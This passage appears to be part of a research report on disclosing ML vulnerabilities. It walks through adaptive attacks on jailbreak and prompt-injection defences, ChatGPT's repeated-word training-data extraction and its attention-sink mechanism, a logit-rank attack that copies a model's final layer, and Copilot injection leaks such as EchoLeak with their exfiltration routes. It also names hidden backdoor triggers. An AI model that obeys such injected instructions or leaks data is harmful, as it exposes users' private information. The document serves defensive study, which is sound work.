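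Athalye and colleagues explained why the defences had appeared to work. Their explanation is a full mechanism because it predicted that the defences would fail once an attacker had a usable slope, and they did. Other people could also use it to check a defence. An attacker who can see inside a network should always do at least as well as one who cannot, so if the outsider does better, the defence is probably hiding the slope. The original results for thermometer encoding already contained this warning. Adversarial examples made for a different network reduced the defended network's accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger direct attack left it at 80%.

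Requiring researchers to explain why a fix works would therefore have been more useful in 2018 than requiring them to explain the vulnerability. The requirement would also have been much easier to meet, since three people explained seven defences in one paper, whereas researchers still dispute the cause of adversarial examples.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows it

Athalye and colleagues recommended that every paper proposing a defence include an adaptive attack, which is designed after the defence is finished by someone who knows exactly how it works. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) still names hidden or misleading gradients as the most common reason for wrong claims of robustness, so researchers have accepted the recommendation more readily than they have followed it.

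In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that researchers usually tested early defences for language models on fixed lists of old attacks, or with general-purpose attacks not adapted to the defence. Nasr's team attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using automated searches and a contest for more than 500 people. Original evaluations of most of these defences found that almost no attacks succeeded, but the team's adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the 12.

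Defences of every type failed. For two defences that add instructions or markings to the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1% to over 95%. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, it rose from 2% to 96%. Of four separate detectors, three failed more than 90% of the time and the best failed 71% of the time. Nasr and colleagues still think detectors are worth having, because they stop unsophisticated attackers.

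One of these tests gives a rare measurement of how much an explanation helps an attacker. A defence called MELON depends partly on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of the defence and 95% with full knowledge. Knowing how the defence worked helped the attacker, but secrecy would not have made MELON safe. The test covered one defence on one model, and it measured the effect of explaining a defence, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of explaining a vulnerability.

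None of these tests required an agreed account of why jailbreaks or prompt injections work. That is good evidence for the outcome-oriented view that people can judge a fix by trying to break it. But passing a test shows only that a defence withstood the attackers who tried. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human contestants collectively succeeded every time, so a developer who relied on the search alone would have missed many failures. Someone who knew the cause might rule out a whole group of attacks at once.

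Some newer work follows the norm. *RATION* (2026), which proposes a way to control what AI agents may do, gives its test attackers a description of the defence and up to 200 attempts per task. It also acknowledges that the defences it compares itself with may look stronger than they are, because they did not face attacks designed against them.

Such tests should take less work as AI agents improve. In early 2025 the agent in *AutoAdvExBench* broke 18 of 24 image defences written as exercises, but only 9 of 51 in real research code. Agents have improved so much since then that current ones would probably break far more of the research defences. If so, asking a developer to include an adaptive test with a fix is a smaller burden than it was in 2018.

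### Guesses presented as explanations

An author required to give a cause may simply give the most plausible one. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complained that machine-learning papers often present speculation as explanation, and that readers then repeat it as fact. One of their examples is Steinhardt's own claim that high dimensionality and irrelevant features give an attacker "more room to construct attacks". He had run no experiment to check it. Later work on dimensions makes the idea look reasonable, but his readers had no way of knowing it was a guess.

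Lipton and Steinhardt's best-known example is batch normalisation, which makes networks train faster by rescaling the numbers that pass between layers. Its inventors said it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", the change in each layer's inputs as the earlier layers learn. Lipton and Steinhardt objected that the original paper never defined this precisely enough to test, although later papers called it well known.

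In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the accepted explanation that batch normalisation helps by stabilising the inputs to each layer. They added random noise after the batch-normalisation layers and kept changing it during training, which made the inputs to the next layers very unstable. If the explanation were right, this should have removed the benefit. But the network trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation, and much better than one with none, even though its inputs were less stable than in either. The researchers argue that batch normalisation helps by making the loss change more smoothly, so that training can take larger steps.

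The mistaken explanation did little practical harm, because batch normalisation works whatever the reason. A mistaken cause in a vulnerability disclosure could do more harm, since developers might repair the wrong part of the system and stop looking for the real fault. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that authors ask whether they would rely on an explanation to make predictions or to get a system working. They also praise the paper that introduced dropout, another training technique, for keeping its speculation in a section marked "Motivation". Researchers who disclose a vulnerability could likewise say whether a cause is tested, suspected or unknown. Lipton and Steinhardt would still rather see an idea published than held back for failing to meet their standards.

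Peer review does not seem to have enforced a stricter standard. ICLR's reviewers accepted the seven defences before anyone had worked out why they appeared to work, and Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that reviewers often feel obliged to accept strong results with weak explanations. Attack papers now discuss ethics. Nasr and colleagues include a statement about possible misuse, the treatment of their human participants and their contact with the companies whose models they used in the contest. They argue that withholding their methods would be more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. In the statement, they do not discuss whether an attack paper should also explain why the models are vulnerable.

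## Training data extracted from ChatGPT: an exploit blocked before its cause was known

Researchers can download and inspect many image classifiers, but only OpenAI can inspect ChatGPT. In 2023 a team found that ChatGPT would recite text from its training data when told to repeat a word. OpenAI blocked the attack around the time the team published it. A causal account of the odd behaviour in other models appeared in March 2025, but it did not explain how the training text got out. In the meantime, eight of the same researchers helped to find another vulnerability in OpenAI's models, whose cause they understood before they reported it. The two cases are unusually comparable because they involved largely the same researchers, the same developer and a similar embargo.

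### What the repeated word released

Language models memorise some of the text they learn from. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a passage extractable if someone without access to the training data can find a prompt that makes the model reproduce it exactly. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens in a row. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so they compared its output with nine terabytes of public text, mostly from the web. This automatic comparison missed many matches. It found matches for 70 of 494 outputs, while searching the internet by hand found matches for 150.

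Under ordinary attacks, only 0.02% of the tokens ChatGPT produced belonged to passages copied from training data, compared with 0.85% for a sister model that OpenAI had not designed for conversation. But when the researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word indefinitely, it often stopped after a few hundred repetitions and wrote something unrelated, which they call divergence. Most of the unrelated text was nonsense, but a small part was training data. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters long. Of the outputs they checked for personal information, 16.9% contained real memorised details, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They estimated that an attacker with more money could recover about a gigabyte, although this assumes that ChatGPT's memorisation follows the same curve as an open model's.

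OpenAI's conversational training had hidden the memorised text without removing it. When the team prompted ChatGPT with the beginnings of 1,000 passages it had already reproduced under attack, it supplied the next 50 tokens in only 3.5% of cases, compared with 75% for the sister model. The usual memorisation tests would therefore have missed nearly all of the memorised text in ChatGPT.

### What the finders knew when they published

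Nasr noticed the behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on something else, according to the team's post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. The team realised its significance on 31 July, when they found ChatGPT's output in a public collection of training text. They sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, after a 90-day embargo.

Several other researchers independently discovered the trick in early August but did not realise that the model was reciting training data. Breitenbach and Wood (2024) recount in *Bye Bye Bye* that security staff at Dropbox had noticed in April that repeated characters made OpenAI's models ignore instructions. The staff published this in the summer and took the strange answers for hallucinations. To recognise the vulnerability, all these people only needed to compare the answers with training text, which is much easier than explaining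 the mechanism.

Nasr and colleagues suggested three possible causes, which they labelled as speculation. OpenAI might have trained ChatGPT on the same text many times, which earlier work had linked to greater memorisation. Repeating a single token might also be inherently unstable. In the sister model, the probability of continuing to repeat a single-token word fell from 90% to below 0.1% soon after 250 repetitions, while for words of two or three tokens it stayed above 99% for thousands of repetitions. Or repetition might imitate the marker that separates documents during training, after which a model learns to disregard all earlier text. They had some evidence for this from LLaMA 7B, an open model, where the internal vectors of repeated tokens grew increasingly similar to those of the marker that opens a text.

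The team's post distinguishes the exploit from the vulnerability. The exploit was the request to repeat a word, which OpenAI could block by filtering it or training the model to refuse it. The vulnerabilities were that language models can diverge and that they memorise training data. The researchers warned that quite different exploits might use the same vulnerabilities, and that developers tend to make the smallest change that stops a known attack.

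### What OpenAI changed, and what still worked

404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* that ChatGPT had begun to flag such requests as a violation of its terms. OpenAI also filtered out prompts containing many repetitions of one token.

In January 2024 Dropbox researchers Breitenbach and Wood found by chance that repeating a two-token phrase still made GPT-3.5 diverge, and they then found other phrases that worked on GPT-4. The filter's gap closely matched the original disclosure, in which Nasr and colleagues had reported that words of more than one token never caused ChatGPT to diverge. That was true of the requests they had tried, which asked the model to do the repeating, but Breitenbach and Wood put the repetitions in the prompt itself. They reported the problem on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI's filter covered such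 phrases too.

Their evidence of memorisation was weaker than the original team's. The best GPT-3.5 example matched a software manual in several stretches, but the longest was 43 tokens, so it would have failed the 50-token test. OpenAI nevertheless confirmed that both findings were training-data extraction.

Neither version of the filter removed the memorised text. The later, peer-reviewed version of the work, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks that recovered thousands of training examples from ChatGPT and other commercial models. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that four commercial models each reproduced thousands of words of a Harry Potter novel nearly verbatim. The longest continuous passages ranged from 821 words in GPT-4.1 to 9,070 in Gemini 2.5 Pro.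 Developers have since replaced those models, but the vulnerability outlasted the exploit that OpenAI blocked in 2023.

### How repetition creates a false beginning

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the divergence to a normal part of how language models work. These models consist of many layers, and in each layer, components called attention heads let a token gather information from itself and from earlier tokens. For token *i*, a head's output is, apart from a final rescaling,

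*a*<sub>i1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>i2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>ii</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub>

Each *v* is a vector of information from one token, and each *a* is the attention from token *i* to that token. The attention values must add up to 1, so a head cannot set them all to zero. Models put the spare attention on the first token, which contributes almost nothing to the result. Researchers call such a token an attention sink, and models cannot write fluently without it.

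To create a sink, the model has to identify the first token. In Llama 2, heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the one they are processing. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself, which leaves a distinctive mark on its vector. In the next layer, a couple of neurons respond to the mark by making the vector very large. Later layers then attend to that token.

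Repetition produces the same mark by accident. Suppose a prompt has *k* ordinary tokens followed by *n* copies of one token, all with the same vector *v*, and suppose for simplicity that the head spreads its attention evenly. Its output for the last copy is then

(*k* / (*k* + *n*)) × (average vector of the ordinary tokens) + (*n* / (*k* + *n*)) × *v*

With 10 ordinary tokens and 990 copies, the ordinary tokens contribute only 1%. As *n* grows, the output approaches *v*, which is what the head would produce if the word stood alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't assume even attention. The model therefore processes the later copies as first tokens, and they become false sinks that disrupt everything after them. This explanation is close to the third guess from 2023, so publishing that guess, clearly labelled as one, was useful.

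### Testing the account

The researchers tested the steps of this explanation separately. They found that after a word had been repeated hundreds of times, the first layer's output for it became nearly the same as its output for the word on its own. When they switched off the suspected neurons in Llama 1, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, the abnormally large vectors shrank for both the true first token and the repeated ones, which is good evidence that the same mechanism produces both.

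The account also predicted a failure that nobody had reported. In Llama 2, different heads handle different groups of tokens. If a head can detect a first token only by failing to find tokens outside its group, then a sequence of different tokens from one group should cause the same error as repetition. Such sequences did cause it, producing vectors almost as large as those of real first tokens. A filter for repetition would miss this variant, which Yona and colleagues call the cluster attack.

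They also derived a patch. A sink should never form at the second token, so the patch records the responsible neuron's activation there and sets the neuron to that value on all later tokens. The true first token keeps its sink. In the examples they give, the patched model kept repeating the word as asked. They describe the loss in performance on five standard tests as negligible, which seems fair for Llama 2, whose scores changed by less than one point. But Mistral became slightly worse on all five, and Llama 1 lost 1.83 points on a test of truthfulness.

 

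The account has important limits. Yona and colleagues studied only open models, and found the first layer's exact behaviour was peculiar to Llama 2. Some words do not create false sinks however often they appear. The patch also does not fully remove such models' general difficulty with repeated tokens.

### What remains unexplained about ChatGPT

Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether ChatGPT diverged for this reason. The explanation fits the finding that only single-token words worked, because a repeated two-token phrase doesn't average out to one token's vector. Dropbox's success with two-token phrases seems to contradict it, unless both tokens belonged to the same group, as in the cluster attack. Checking whether they did would require ChatGPT's weights.

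The account also doesn't explain memorisation, or why a model that has lost its place outputs training text instead of nonsense. Yona and colleagues say this remains unclear. Their example from a model with public training data was a loose paraphrase of a web page about 3D printing, which would not have counted as extracted data in 2023. They also did not measure how often the cluster attack releases training data. Some conditions for memorisation are better understood. Nasr and colleagues found more of it in larger models and in models trained repeatedly on the same text. A developer can use those findings to reduce memorisation without knowing why a repeated word exposes memorised text.

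If OpenAI had known about false sinks in November 2023, it would have had a reason to look beyond exact repetition of one token. But it could also have tried repeated phrases without any theory, much as adaptive attackers probe a defence. The explanation would probably have improved the filter, but the memorised text would have remained in the model. A rule requiring a tested mechanism before publication would have delayed the report by more than fifteen months, and even then only half of the mechanism would have been available.

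### A vulnerability that follows from the mathematics

In the second case, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that users of some commercial services could work out the size of a hidden part of the model and copy its final layer. The researchers knew the cause from the start, because the attack follows directly from how the last step of a language model works.

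Before a model chooses its next token, it summarises the text so far in a hidden vector *h* with *d* numbers. It then multiplies *h* by a matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to give every token a score:

*z* = *Wh*

The vocabulary is usually much larger than *d*. GPT-4's vocabulary, for example, has about 100,000 tokens, while the open LLaMA models have hidden sizes between 4,096 and 8,192. So each list of scores, though very long, contains only *d* independent pieces of information.

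Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden size of two, whose matrix turns a hidden vector (*a*, *b*) into the scores *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Three prompts might give:

| Prompt | Hidden vector (secret) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Second | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Third | (−1, 3) | −1 | 3 | 2 | −4 |

An outsider sees only the scores, but can notice that the third row is twice the first minus the second. Every further prompt will also give a combination of the first two rows. The number of independent rows, called the rank, is therefore two, and so is the hidden size. In general, if *H* contains the hidden vectors for many prompts as its columns, the scores form the matrix *Z* = *WH*, and

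rank(*Z*) ≤ *d*

The two are equal when *W* and *H* both have rank *d*, which is almost always true once there are enough varied prompts.

Computers round their numbers, so Carlini and colleagues looked for the point at which additional independent directions became negligibly small. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the number of significant directions stopped growing at 2,048. For the smallest GPT-2, they got 757 instead of the official 768, and inspection showed that the model was using only 757 directions at its normal precision.

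Commercial services did not show complete lists of scores, but some returned the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens and let users add a bias to the scores of chosen tokens. Users could combine these features to work out the remaining scores. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the hidden sizes of two older models, ada and babbage, for $1 and $2, and their final matrices for $4 and $12. Finding the size of GPT-3.5 models cost $200 to $800. OpenAI confirmed that all the sizes were correct.

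The same reasoning shows the attack's limits. Outsiders can recover *W* only up to multiplication by an unknown matrix, because different internal weights can produce identical scores. The method also does not extend to the preceding layer, because the steps in between are not linear. A developer who read the explanation could tell that the attack exposed only one layer of the model.

### Choosing a fix from the cause

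According to a post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the idea dates to 2020, but the researchers saw no use for it until October 2023. They notified the affected companies in December. Google changed its service after the 90-day embargo, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper came out that month.

Because the developers knew the cause, they could choose where to interrupt the attack. The paper's main options were:

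| Change | Why it should help | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the bias setting | Attackers lose their way of reading hidden scores | Customers use it to control the model's output |
| Forbid combining bias with log-probabilities | Reading the scores becomes much more expensive | The attack remains possible |
| Limit biased requests for each prompt | An attacker needs at least *d* scores per prompt | The service must keep track of all users' requests |
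| Add a nonlinear step to the final layer | The rank no longer equals the hidden size | The extra layer is large and inefficient |
| Add false dimensions filled with noise | The model appears larger than it is | The noise must be too weak to affect answers |

OpenAI and Google restricted the use of bias and log-probabilities together. Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker could still infer the scores by watching how the bias changed the model's choice of token. Their best method of this kind needed 3.7 requests per score, about 15 times as many as before. The fix was incomplete, as many software patches are, but the developers knew exactly what it left open and roughly how many requests an attack would need. By contrast, OpenAI learned of the gap in its repeated-word filter only because Dropbox happened to find it. Anthropic had never offered the bias setting, so its models were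 not vulnerable to this attack.

Scores can still reveal other information, such as the number format a model uses. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues identified this format from 20 log-probabilities in a single request, including for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Their method depends on a different property of the scores, so fixing the rank attack would not necessarily stop it.

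Explaining the cause in this case also explained the attack, because anyone who knows that the rank equals the hidden size knows what to measure. Carlini and colleagues argued that attackers would probably have found something so simple anyway, and another team did find it independently. At OpenAI's request, Carlini and colleagues withheld the hidden sizes of the GPT-3.5 models. Withholding them achieved little, because the other team's paper, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren, 2024), gave an estimate of about 4,096 for one of the models.

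### Who can find the cause

Outsiders could explain the rank attack without the weights because it follows from a design that most language models share. False sinks depend on how training shaped particular heads and neurons, and finding them required access to the weights. Some finders could therefore easily meet a duty to explain the mechanism, while others could not meet it at all, depending on the kind of flaw they found. The developer has the weights in both cases, so asking it to investigate is more reasonable, though access alone doesn't guarantee an answer.

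Anthropic's work on its own models gives some idea of how often an investigation succeeds. *Circuit Tracing* introduced attribution graphs, which show some of the steps between a prompt and an answer. The method trains a replacement model, made of more interpretable parts, to imitate part of the original. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a replacement with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. When the prompt called for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph suggested that Claude first identified Texas and then Austin. To test this, the researchers replaced the Texas features in Claude itself with California ones, and it answered "Sacramento".

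Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In those cases, the graphs still captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Anthropic added that even short prompts took a few hours of work. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, but false sinks begin with a mistake in attention. A graph might have shown the neurons that enlarge the repeated tokens, but probably not why the first layer had marked them.

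The one-in-four figure is a rough estimate from March 2025 for a model released in 2024. It covers prompts in general, so it is not a success rate for explaining attacks. Two months later, Anthropic (2025) released the tools for use on open-weight models. Outsiders can now investigate those models in a similar way, but they cannot investigate a closed service this way unless its developer gives them access.

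Researchers have continued to explain particular attacks. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) examines attacks that make an application reveal its developer's hidden instructions. When these attacks succeed, the model's attention shifts from the instructions forbidding disclosure towards the attacker's request. The researchers measured each stage of the attention calculation and found almost no difference between the instructions and the request in the tokens' internal vectors. The difference became large only at the final step, which converts raw attention scores into shares that add up to 1. Developers can use this finding to decide where to intervene, but it covers only one family of attacks, on models whose internals the researchers could measure.

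Both attackers and defenders have used knowledge of attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes attacks that place a hidden trigger at a sink, where it is more likely to survive attempts to remove it. It also covers a defence called Surgery, which monitors how much attention heads' use of sinks differs between harmful examples and refusals, and adjusts training to stop the model from learning the harmful behaviour.

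## Prompt injection in Microsoft 365 Copilot: a known cause without a complete fix

OpenAI blocked the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT before anyone could explain it. By contrast, researchers have had a good general explanation for years of prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in what it reads, but developers still have no complete fix. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, is a useful example because several teams have published attacks on it since June 2025.

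### EchoLeak

When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches the emails, files and chats that the employee can open and adds relevant passages to the language model's prompt. The search can also retrieve an email from a stranger. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how researchers at Aim Security used such an email to make Copilot send out private data. The victim had to ask Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email, but did not have to open the email or click on anything. The attacker could then obtain anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any internal documents that Copilot had retrieved.

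Microsoft had expected such attacks and set up several defences. A classifier scanned incoming text for injected instructions, but missed this email because the instructions read like a request to the human recipient. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but did not recognise every way of writing a link. The model could therefore put private data into the address of an image, which the user's browser would request automatically. The browser accepted images only from a list of trusted domains, but a Microsoft service on that list would fetch outside addresses on request, and so passed the data to the attacker.

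Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. According to *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), Microsoft tried a fix in April, found further problems in May, and took five months in all. Aim's cofounder, Adir Gruss, considered that very long and attributed it partly to the flaw's novelty, since it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) dates the full fix to May. Aim disclosed the flaw publicly on 11 June.

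Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. Outsiders cannot easily check this. Victims might not have noticed an attack, because the email could also include an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source.

### The official record and the finders' account

The CVE record for EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711, has a one-sentence description. In the copy at GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, the description gives the cause of the leak as "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot", and the type is CWE-74, a broad category for all injection flaws. An older copy, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), has the narrower CWE-77, command injection, so the label has become less precise over time. CWE-1427, the entry closest to prompt injection, would have been a better match, but CWE-74 satisfies the CVE rule.

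Microsoft's advisory adds little about the flaw. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces its text, in which Microsoft says that it has fully mitigated the vulnerability, that users need do nothing, and that it issued the identifier for transparency. Readers of the two kinds of account could learn quite different things:

| Reader | From the CVE record and the advisory | From the finders' account |
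|---|---|---|
| Copilot customer | The severity, and that a fix is in place | Which data an attacker could have reached |
| Developer of another assistant | That Copilot had some kind of injection flaw | Which common defences failed, and why the same could happen elsewhere |
| Researcher checking the fix | Almost nothing, not even a version number | Which parts of the chain to test again |
| Attacker | Which product to study | A method to adapt to other products |

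The fuller account was not always reliable. Ravia writes that, to Aim's knowledge, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. But Aim Security's Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, attributes the problem to Copilot's default configuration and mentions a setting that makes Copilot ignore external emails. A customer worried about the next attack would want to know which is right.

Neither Microsoft's advisory nor Aim's account explains what Microsoft changed. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips some kinds of links and images from outside content, and that customers can restrict its use of external messages. If so, Microsoft blocked the route Aim used and let customers reduce their exposure, but the model can still treat data as instructions.

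Ravia's account contains enough detail to rebuild the attack. Microsoft had already fixed Copilot when the account was published, so the risk was mainly to users of similar products. Gruss said Aim hoped publication would alert other vendors. Aim also sold protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to stress that the problem was general, although independent specialists agree that it is general.

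### Why models confuse data with instructions

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compared the problem with an older attack on databases. The NCSC published the article in December 2025. SQL is a language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose a website builds an SQL command to look up a customer by pasting in whatever name a visitor types. A visitor can type a command instead of a name, and the database will run it, because it receives a single piece of text and cannot distinguish the developer's part from the visitor's.

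Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. Because the command's structure is already fixed, the database treats the text as a name even if it looks like SQL. The developer doesn't need a list of malicious inputs, and no wording gets around the separation. SQL injection is now rare on websites, though David C notes that developers widely adopted safer methods only after a decade of breaches.

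A language model has no equivalent of the blank. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved text into one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts the next token from all of them. In David C's example, a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains a hidden instruction to approve the candidate. Developers can mark the CV as data, train the model to prioritize real instructions, or scan for suspicious text. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed. But whether the model respects the marking depends on the same prediction process that the attacker is trying to influence, so nothing guarantees that the model will treat the CV only as data.

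This explains the cause at the level of the system's design. It predicts that an assistant which reads strangers' text will sometimes follow instructions in it, and that a filter for known wordings will miss others. It doesn't predict which wording will work on which model, or how often. A developer would need to study the model's internals to predict that, but can see why the EchoLeak email could work without doing so.

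Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. He blames the "lethal trifecta", his term for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the leak, even if the model still follows the attacker's instructions. The security researcher Johann Rehberger points out in *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, published on Embrace The Red, that Copilot needs the first two to do its job. Most mitigations therefore concentrate on the ways to send data out.

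Rehberger had reported a data leak through images in Microsoft's Bing Chat in 2023. Microsoft was the first company to address the problem, followed by the developers of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and others. So the general cause of EchoLeak and the main route by which it leaked data had been public for about two years. A rule requiring finders to explain the mechanism would have given Microsoft little new information about the cause. Microsoft lacked a complete list of the ways data could leave Copilot.

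### Leaks after EchoLeak

Researchers have since reported several more leaks in Copilot products:

| Flaw | Fixed | Where the attacker's instructions came from | Same cause as EchoLeak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59252 | By October 2025 | Not public in the record | Unclear |
| CVE-2026-24299 | 5 March 2026 | A shared document | Yes |
| SearchLeak | By June 2026 | A link that the victim clicked | Only in part |
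| CoSnitch | 18 August 2026 | A link that the victim clicked | Probably only in part |
| ReLeak, three chains | 17 September to 15 November 2026 | An email | Yes |

Rehberger's flaw, CVE-2026-24299, is a clear variant. Hidden instructions in a Word document made Copilot search the user's mailbox and put an email's contents into a web address. But the data left by a new route. Microsoft had recently let Copilot display small web pages inside a chat. The feature blocked ordinary images, but a page could still request a font from an outside server. Rehberger reported this on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft fixed it 140 days later. He also showed that a document could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, so that Copilot leaked secrets from later conversations too. Microsoft had reported that part fixed in December.

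SearchLeak had the same symptom as EchoLeak, but part of it had a different cause. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a link to Microsoft's own website that contained a search query. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot ran the query as though the victim had typed it. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data would have followed the attacker's instructions, because the application presented them as the user's request. Microsoft could prevent this completely with ordinary software, for instance by making users confirm a query that comes from a link.

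The last part of the chain does share a cause with EchoLeak. In both attacks, the browser trusted a Microsoft service that would fetch an outside address on request: a Teams service in EchoLeak and Bing's image search in SearchLeak. Ravia's account listed all the trusted domains in 2025, including Bing. Anyone who understood why the Teams service was dangerous could have checked the other domains for similar services. It isn't public whether Microsoft did this, but the Bing route still worked a year later. Readers of the published explanation could tell fairly precisely where to look for variants, and someone outside Microsoft reported the next one.

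CoSnitch let an attacker take data from the Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar accounts that a victim had connected to the consumer version of Copilot. As with SearchLeak, the victim clicked a link carrying a prompt that ran as soon as the page loaded, and one click was enough. Breached.Company dates Varonis's report to December 2025, about eight months before the fix. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that CoSnitch also planted material in Copilot's memory, so the attack may have had more than one cause.

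The newest leaks are the closest to EchoLeak, and the same research team, now part of Cato Networks, found them. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three zero-click attacks on 3 December 2026. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each began with hidden instructions in an email. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) lists the ways data got out: an image address, a link to a saved file, and code that Copilot ran. The code worked even though Microsoft's documentation said that such code could not contact outside servers. The team concluded that "too little progress has been made".

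Fixing the reported chain did not protect Copilot against the wider class of attacks. But the number of leaks is a poor measure of how good the fixes were, because researchers study Copilot closely and nobody publishes the attacks that failed. Copilot also gained features during this period, and each new feature can create another way for data to leak. The researchers who found CoSnitch and ReLeak knew of no real attacks that used them, so there is no sign yet that the published explanations helped criminals.

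The official records would not have revealed the pattern. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) and *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) reproduce descriptions of two flaws that differ only in the product's name and list command injection as the cause. Rehberger's account lets readers classify the first flaw, but nobody could tell from the record alone whether the second was a variant of EchoLeak, the result of an incomplete fix or something unrelated.

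### Designs that assume the model will be fooled

Developers who know the cause can limit what the model can do when an attack succeeds, instead of relying on it to recognise attacks. David C recommends non-AI safeguards for this, and passes on a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Copilot would then lose access to internal files as soon as it read a stranger's email. This would have stopped EchoLeak, but it would also prevent Copilot from answering questions that require both the email and an internal file.

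Reddy and Gujral propose a softer version, which puts outside text between special tags and tells the model never to follow commands inside them. They call this strict partitioning, but it still depends on the model obeying the instruction, and David C includes such tags among the measures that only make attacks harder. In the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues, defences that marked the prompt or added to it failed almost every time.

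CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, comes much closer to a parameterised query. David C describes their paper as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of Monday's meeting to the address in Dana's latest email. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

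1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but none of the emails or files. It writes a short program that opens the minutes, finds the address in Dana's email and sends the minutes there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email without showing it to the privileged model.
3. A second, "quarantined" model reads the email and returns the address. This model cannot use any tools.
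4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and the people who may read it, and carries the labels over to anything the program makes from that data.
5. Before the program sends anything, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. If the action breaks the policy, the interpreter refuses or asks the user.

If a hidden instruction in the email asks for the payroll file as well, nothing happens, because the program contains no step that opens it and the quarantined model cannot add one. But the attacker can still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address. Separating the two models is therefore not enough, and CaMeL also needs the labels. If the program combines data *a* and *b* into a new document *c*, then

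readers(*c*) = readers(*a*) ∩ readers(*b*)

so only people who may read both *a* and *b* may read *c*. A policy could allow the assistant to send a document only to its permitted readers, and the attacker's address would fail that check.

Untrusted text cannot change which steps the program contains, and no action can break the policy without the user's approval. These guarantees hold however badly the models behave, as long as the interpreter works correctly and the policy covers the right actions. They don't cover the content of an answer, so a malicious email could still make the quarantined model write a misleading summary.

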